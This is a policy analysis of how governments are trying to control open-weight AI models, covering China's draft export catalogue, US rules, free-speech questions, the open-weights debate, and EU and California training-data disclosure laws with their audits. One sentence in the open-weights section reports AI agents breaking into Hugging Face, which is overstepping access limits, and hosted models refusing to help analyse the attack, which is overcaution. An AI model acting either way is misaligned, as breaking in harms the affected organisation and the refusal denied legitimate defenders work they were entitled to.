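China has moved closer to controlling open weights themselves. On 16 October 2026 its ministries of commerce and of science and technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of exports that are banned or need a licence. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be banned and 17 would need a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Chinese analysts quoted by the state newspaper Global Times in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the purpose was to protect national security and keep core technologies from leaving the country.

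The most important entry for open models requires a licence for the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture and optimisation methods of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the global top ten. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) explains that the ranking can be for general performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of user requests. The draft does not specify who ranks the models, so a model that tops one narrow list could need a licence.

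| Model | Threshold it meets | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion parameters | Weights public since July, so exempt |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion parameters | Weights public since early November, after interim registration began |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, Qwen 3.8 Max, ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Licence needed for any weights not already public |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Top ten, if officials accept usage rankings | Weights public, so exempt |

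No Chinese model released by 20 October met the first threshold. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that threshold, because Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones. They often build mixture-of-experts models, which need less computation for their size, so a threshold based on parameters covers more Chinese models than one based on operations. But a company could avoid the parameter threshold by releasing a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

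Two further entries depend on the training data. A model trained on "core data", whose leak could pose a particularly serious threat to political security, the economy or public order, could not leave China. One trained on "important data", a lower category, would need a licence to do so. These rules would apply even if the data itself stayed in China. NIH similarly treats models trained on its genomic data as a form of that data.

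A model trained on important data would be exempt from that entry if the public can lawfully obtain the data. It would also be exempt if the developer had taken the necessary safety measures and the important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training material, had not substantially improved the developer's core technology in the field concerned, and did not reappear in outputs. In a collection of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, so that limit alone would allow a great deal of sensitive text. The condition on outputs is harder for open models to meet, because their publishers cannot filter what users generate.

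The draft exempts technology that is already public, including through open release and academic papers. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) adds that foreign customers could still use models through websites, apps and APIs. Developers who want to publish new weights above the thresholds would use "automatic licensing", which a ministry spokesperson described as reporting and exporting immediately. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, points out that China has no automatic licensing procedure for technology, and that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days.

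A two-week wait would hardly affect a developer that spends months on a model, but the ministry could later slow the process down. Colville thinks the government mainly wants to monitor releases for now, but has gained the means to delay or block them. Catherine Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* reaches much the same conclusion. That conclusion fits the leadership's other statements, since Xi Jinping had urged an AI conference in July to encourage open source, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

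One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the ministries adopt the new catalogue, exporters must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner, or if the ministry tells them to. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it is still unsettled which activities companies must register.

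Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro about three weeks after registration began. Anyone in the world can use its weights under the licence, so Moonshot had good reason to register, but it is unclear whether it did. DeepSeek may also have needed to register before 20 October, when it published DeepInfer, a system that makes models run more efficiently. The draft lists methods for speeding up leading models as well as the models themselves.

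The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue. The delay gives developers a reason to publish weights quickly, because any released before the final catalogue would be exempt. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that withdrawing them afterwards would have no practical effect.

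### Personal data and foreign buyers

The EAR mostly concern information about making and using things, so they seldom cover personal records. The US Justice Department addressed these in a separate rule that took effect in April 2025. It restricts deals that would give bulk sensitive data about Americans to six countries of concern, including China, Russia and Iran, or to people and companies tied to them. The thresholds apply to the data involved over twelve months:

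| Type of data | Rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

An American company may not sell or license such data to a covered buyer, even after removing the names or encrypting it. If it sells to a buyer in any other foreign country, the contract must forbid resale to the countries of concern. It may hire suppliers or staff connected with those countries, but it must usually follow federal security requirements if they could see the data.

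The Justice Department also applied the rule to a trained model in one of its examples. The American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health data, which the chatbot can repeat when prompted. The subsidiary licenses access to customers worldwide, including its parent company. The department treats this as a prohibited transaction because the subsidiary knew, or should have known, that users could extract the data. Research on extracting training data from models makes it harder for developers to claim ignorance, especially if they hand over the weights.

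The rule is less useful against open release. It covers sales, licences and similar commercial deals, which may not include free uploads. It also leaves out data lawfully available from unrestricted public sources, so a Chinese developer can still train on a public web crawl that contains Americans' details. The rule therefore mainly controls private collections, such as a hospital's records, before anyone uses them for training.

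### Whether publishing weights is speech

American courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. Officials told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour by two to one, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another and that officials had too much discretion to refuse permission. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before those judges could decide, so the ruling is not binding.

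Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Officials allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but not the same chapter in electronic form. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that the government may regulate what code makes computers do if it has a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the rules met this test.

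Weights are harder to protect as speech than source code, because nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers and learn from them the way a programmer can learn from an encryption routine. In that respect they are closer to object code. But researchers share models so that others can check and extend their results, and sharing the weights is often the only practical way to do this. Even if a court accepted this argument, it would probably apply the weaker protection from Junger's case, because people mainly want weights to run them.

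Even under that standard, the government would have to show that a restriction achieves something. This would be difficult where equally capable models are available elsewhere, as Anthropic's tests in June suggested they were. A licence system that gave officials wide discretion would also raise the concern about censorship in advance that decided Bernstein's case. The government would have a stronger case for a narrow control on one model that demonstrably gave unskilled people a dangerous new ability.

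A ban on foreign weights would affect Americans' right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In January 2025 the Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, mainly because the app collected data on 170 million Americans. That reasoning could support limits on DeepSeek's chatbot, but not on weights that run on an American's own computer and send nothing to China.

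Sanctions raise a related problem because the main US sanctions statute does not let the president ban trade in "informational materials". Legion Legaltech argued in its June lawsuit that Fable's outputs are such materials. Someone who wanted to keep downloading Chinese weights despite sanctions on their developer would make a similar argument, and a model that anyone can download for free arguably fits that description better than a paid service does.

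### Hosts, clouds and business users

Governments could leave publication alone and regulate the companies that make models available. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes the export controls but agrees that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to prevent misuse. Hosting companies and cloud providers can see accounts and payments, and courts can reach their assets.

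Rules for hosting companies are more effective for large models than for small ones. Even quantised to 4 bits, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least 18 Nvidia H100 processors just to hold its weights, so most users have to rent computers from a company that a regulator can find. Such rules would do little to limit the use of a laptop-sized model once people have downloaded it.

BIS now regulates rented computing power, though for a different purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers and owners of advanced chips have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for some data centres that serve companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is a total processing performance (a measure of computing speed) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using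 data centres in third countries to get around its chip controls.

The rule may make it harder for Chinese developers to train their next open models abroad, but it doesn't restrict the weights they have already published or Americans who run them. It is also open to challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider sends the customer nothing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed the bill in January, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

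Other proposals would target the models directly. One would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a version improved by an American start-up and hosted in Europe. Officials would need to decide how far a ban extends to models derived from Chinese ones.

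A ban on hosting Chinese models would work best against companies with compliance departments, which would stop using the models within weeks. Criminals could still download the files from a Chinese platform or a torrent. The ban would therefore mostly affect the people least likely to misuse the models. It would be easier to defend if it aimed to protect those companies, for example from a hidden backdoor, and a government can already protect its own agencies through purchasing rules.

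### The dispute over open weights

The American dispute intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to The Wire China, the model replaced Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for website coding within a day, the first Chinese model to do so. Administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models.

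Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. He also warned that if open-weight models became dominant, the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure, which he called "full AI communism". Truth on the Market replied that both claims misunderstand how markets create value. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from fewer free rivals. Ball's point about investment still deserves an answer, because a company that cannot recover the cost of training has less reason to pay for the next model.

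On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies published a letter against restrictions. In a survey of founders in its network, nearly half of those who replied used open-weight models in their products. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies argued in a second letter that open weights strengthen competition and may be one of the most important paths to safety. Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations also signed it. The signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, and start-ups want cheap models.

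The Atlantic Council gives a better example of the safety benefit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems to analyse the attack, because hosted models had refused to do so.

Some critics of a ban still want developers to be required to reduce risk. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that the companies' campaign went too far if it meant exempting open models from such requirements. Developers could meet these requirements before release, for example by filtering training data or testing their own models with attacks, so the requirements are compatible with open publication. They would be less effective against a foreign developer that ignores American law.

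Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned senators in 2023 that the growth of open models was heading down a dangerous path. In a 2025 interview, however, he called the distinction between open and closed models a red herring, since what matters is how capable a rival model is, and someone still has to host it. In its statement on the June directive, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. If such a process also covered open weights, governments would have to decide before the weights were released.

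Opponents of export controls on open models also doubt that the controls would work. One article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check every recipient's identity, which would destroy open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. Another, also in Just Security, contends that ending open-weight development in the United States would probably not slow China and would push universities, start-ups and governments elsewhere towards Chinese models. The shift to Chinese models seems likely, since few of these institutions can afford to train their own. Under China's draft catalogue, however, the next version of a model they adopt could need a licence from Beijing.

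## Duties to disclose training data

Governments can also let developers publish a model but require them to describe its training data. The European Union and California both do this for open and closed models, and neither makes developers hand over the data itself.

### The EU's public summary

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the models' training content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, nine days after the Commission issued the form that providers must fill in. The form covers every stage of training, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

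| Part of the form | What the provider must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Its name, the model and any model it was built from, the EU release date, types of content, languages, the latest collection date, and size in broad ranges | The exact size and mix of the data |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
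| Private datasets | Whether it licensed data from rights holders, and the names of other private datasets if these are already publicly known | Licensors' names |
| Data it crawled | Its crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Other domains and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services | The amount |
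| Synthetic data | The names of AI models on the market whose outputs it trained on, and a description of any others | The outputs |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned documents | Details of specific works |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Trade secrets |

How much a rights holder learns depends on the size limits. A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text, that the developer used. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name datasets of more than 300 billion tokens. A collection the size of Books3, with nearly 200,000 books of perhaps 130,000 tokens each, would come to about 26 billion tokens, so the developer would only have to describe it in general terms.

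A developer whose crawler visited a million domains must list the 100,000 that supplied the most content, but a small company needs to list at most 1,000. A novelist's personal website would rarely appear on either list. Developers who take web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive, don't have to list the domains those pages came from, because the archive counts as a public dataset. If a developer named the edition it used, the novelist could look up her site in Common Crawl's index.

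For domains below the cut-off, the Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used a site. This is voluntary.

The synthetic data entry is relevant to distillation because a developer that generated training examples with Claude must name Claude. A company that did this secretly would have to admit it or file a false summary.

### Who must file, and what open-source providers escape

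Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary of their training data. Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version, but then only has to describe the data used for the modification. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a modifier normally becomes the provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Almost all fine-tuned models on Hugging Face fall far below that threshold.

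Providers of free and open-source models must publish the summary and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act excuses them from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from supplying documentation to companies that build on the model. To qualify for these exemptions, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The guidelines rule out licences that ban commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Llama's licence would fail this test, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's probably would too.

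A model with "systemic risk" loses both exemptions. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about twice that many, so some of the most capable Chinese open models probably do not qualify for the exemptions.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to request documents, test models, demand changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent one set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries or joined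 informal talks with it. In October the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies, according to the news site Arab48. By early December the Commission appears not to have fined any company for a missing summary.

The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but not whether it used a particular work. If a company omits a pirated library from the form, its employees are most likely to know. The office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints.

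The Act also lets the Commission require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, that would affect only the official download page.

### What the audits found

In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models in the EU without a meaningful summary of their training content. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only four summaries for their *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, plus a similar document from Microsoft that was not labelled as one.

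They graded these five on 242 points, scoring each point 0, 0.5 or 1 and giving more weight to those they considered important. "Transparency" measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct. "Usefulness" measured whether people could find and understand it. Apertus scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33.3% and 24.5%. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

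The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, has continued the audit. It had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 and named 46 other models that it thought should have one. The 64 it had graded received these marks for usefulness:

| Grade | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
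| A or B | 11 | Apertus 1.5, Pleias 1.0, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Adobe Firefly |
| C | 26 | Mistral Large 3, Gemma 4, Grok 4.5 |
| D or F | 27 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4, Phi-4 |

Nearly all the best summaries came from small developers of open models, who mostly train on public datasets and have less to hide from competitors or claimants. Large companies' open models did no better than their closed ones. Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer received the same grades as its closed Muse Spark, C for transparency and D+ for usefulness. OpenAI's gpt-oss and several of IBM's Granite models had no summary. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, but DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance also had one by December. Moonshot AI and Alibaba appear in neither list, so the count of 46 is probably too low.

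A provider could comply fully with the law and still lose marks, because the researchers scored optional fields as if they were mandatory. A high grade also does not mean that a summary reveals much. Bria, an image company, scored 94.7% for usefulness partly because it trains only on licensed data, about which the form calls for very little information.

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, reports that in August no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most said they had used Common Crawl but did not give the edition. Mistral did not identify its crawler, so site owners could not block it by name. Google described whole families of models in a single document. Some companies wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether they had done so for any given model.

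### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites, covering twelve topics. Developers must give the datasets' sources or owners, how the data serves the system's purpose, the number of data points (a range is enough) and their types. They must also state whether the data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains personal information or aggregated consumer information. The remaining topics are any cleaning or processing, the collection period, the dates of first use, and the use of synthetic data.

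California's law requires developers to state whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, but unlike the EU form it does not require a list of domains. It covers systems released since 2022, whether free or paid. It has no exemption for open-source developers and treats fine-tuning that materially changes a system as a new release. It may therefore require a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned chatbot to summarize her fine-tuning data even when EU law does not. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices. There appears to be no compliance audit on the scale of the Dublin one.

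Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over its AI training data law on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. On 4 March 2026 the federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)).

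xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as quoted in Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). California replied in July that the law requires only factual information that helps customers choose a product, which it called "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). Governments have more freedom to require such statements from companies than to compel other speech. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a ruling before the end of the year. Until the court decides otherwise, developers have to comply.

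xAI's trade secret argument depends on how much detail California demands. The company has published summaries for Grok 4.5 and one other model under the EU's rules, which suggests that it can describe its data without giving away anything vital. But those summaries earned only Cs for transparency and usefulness, so they may show only that a vague description is harmless.

### Why developers and the public disagree about detail

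The Commission expects the summaries to help rights holders, and people whose data was used, to assert their rights. It also mentions researchers, companies that want to check a model's data for gaps, and customers who want to know whether a provider trained on their conversations. All of these groups benefit when the summaries are detailed.

Detailed disclosure also helps competitors, because the choice and proportions of data are among the few things that distinguish one developer's training from another's. The Commission therefore does not ask developers for the exact mix of their data. It also asks for less detail about licensed data than about public data, because the rights holders who signed the licence already know about it.

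Developers also have a legal reason to be vague. A company that names a pirated library gives every author whose work is in it evidence for a copyright claim, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle such claims. The Dublin researchers found that no summary mentioned any data source involved in current lawsuits over AI training. A fine for an incomplete summary could well cost less than the claims a complete one would invite.

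Full disclosure can hurt people outside these disputes too. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defend California's law by pointing out that the public learned of child abuse images in the LAION-5B training dataset only because outsiders could inspect it. They are right, but the list of web addresses that let Thiel find the material could also lead others to it. A list of domains is safer, but it probably would not have allowed his investigation.

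### Disclosure that does not publish the data

Disclosing the details of training data only to a regulator protects trade secrets and avoids directing anyone to harmful material. The AI Act already takes this approach for closed models, whose providers must keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they selected it, and give it to the AI Office on request. Open-source providers are exempt unless their models have systemic risk, so for most open models the public summary is the only required account of the data. Confidential disclosure also does little for a novelist, since the AI Office will not search the documentation for her book.

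A searchable index would let an author check whether her work is in the training data. In 2023 *The Atlantic* published a tool that let authors search for their names in the Books3 dataset without giving access to the books. An index can also make the text itself searchable without storing it. *Data Portraits*, a 2023 paper by Marone and Van Durme, proposed doing this with a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at 0. The developer cuts the training data into chunks of, say, 50 tokens and puts each chunk through several hash functions, each of which picks one bit to set to 1. To check a passage of the same length, the software hashes it in the same way and looks at the bits picked. If any of them is still 0, the passage is not one of the chunks. If all are 1, it almost certainly is.

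The 15 trillion tokens used to train the first Apertus would make 300 billion chunks of 50 tokens. At 20 bits per chunk, the index would take up about 750 gigabytes, roughly half the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro quantised to 4 bits. Any 99-token passage copied from the data must contain at least one whole chunk, so the software would test all 50 possible starting points. With 14 hash functions, a passage that was not in the data would produce a false match about once in 300 searches. The novelist could test twenty passages and be nearly certain of the result, provided the developer had used her exact wording.

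Such an index can still leak private data. Someone who knows the text around a phone number and all but its last six digits could search for all million possible numbers and narrow them to about 3,000. The developer could limit the number of searches if it ran the index on its own server, but not if people could download the index. The developer could also leave embarrassing data out of the index. An outsider could sometimes catch this by extracting a passage from the model that is missing from the index.

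*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases in which developers would record each model before deployment, including the amount, type and provenance of its training data. Developers would review each entry twice a year, and the government would keep the contents confidential. Companies that use a model would have to verify that it is registered, and developers that failed to register would face fines based on turnover.

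That check by users would matter most for open models whose developers a regulator cannot reach. But the proposal covers only models more capable than those of 2024, so it would leave out the small models that people download most. The novelist could not see the entry, as with technical documentation.

### What disclosure does for control

Disclosing training data does not stop the data from spreading. Even a complete summary does not remove data from a model's weights, withdraw copies or prevent anyone from extracting memorised text. Disclosure also comes late for open models, because the EU summary is due only when the model goes on the market. Thousands of people may have downloaded the weights by the time an author reads the summary.

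Disclosure mainly helps people use other means of control. A site owner who learns a crawler's name can block it before the developer trains its next model. An author who learns from a training data summary that a developer used a dataset containing her book can bring a claim without first paying for extraction tests. A company choosing between two open models can prefer the one whose sources it can check, as European privacy regulators expect it to do. The disclosure form also makes providers name the model they started from, which would save investigators some work in tracing derivatives.

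Disclosure duties depend on honest and specific answers, and developers who risk large legal claims have the least reason to give them. Fines could change that for companies with business in Europe, but they will do little to make an anonymous uploader describe the data used to train a fine-tuned model.
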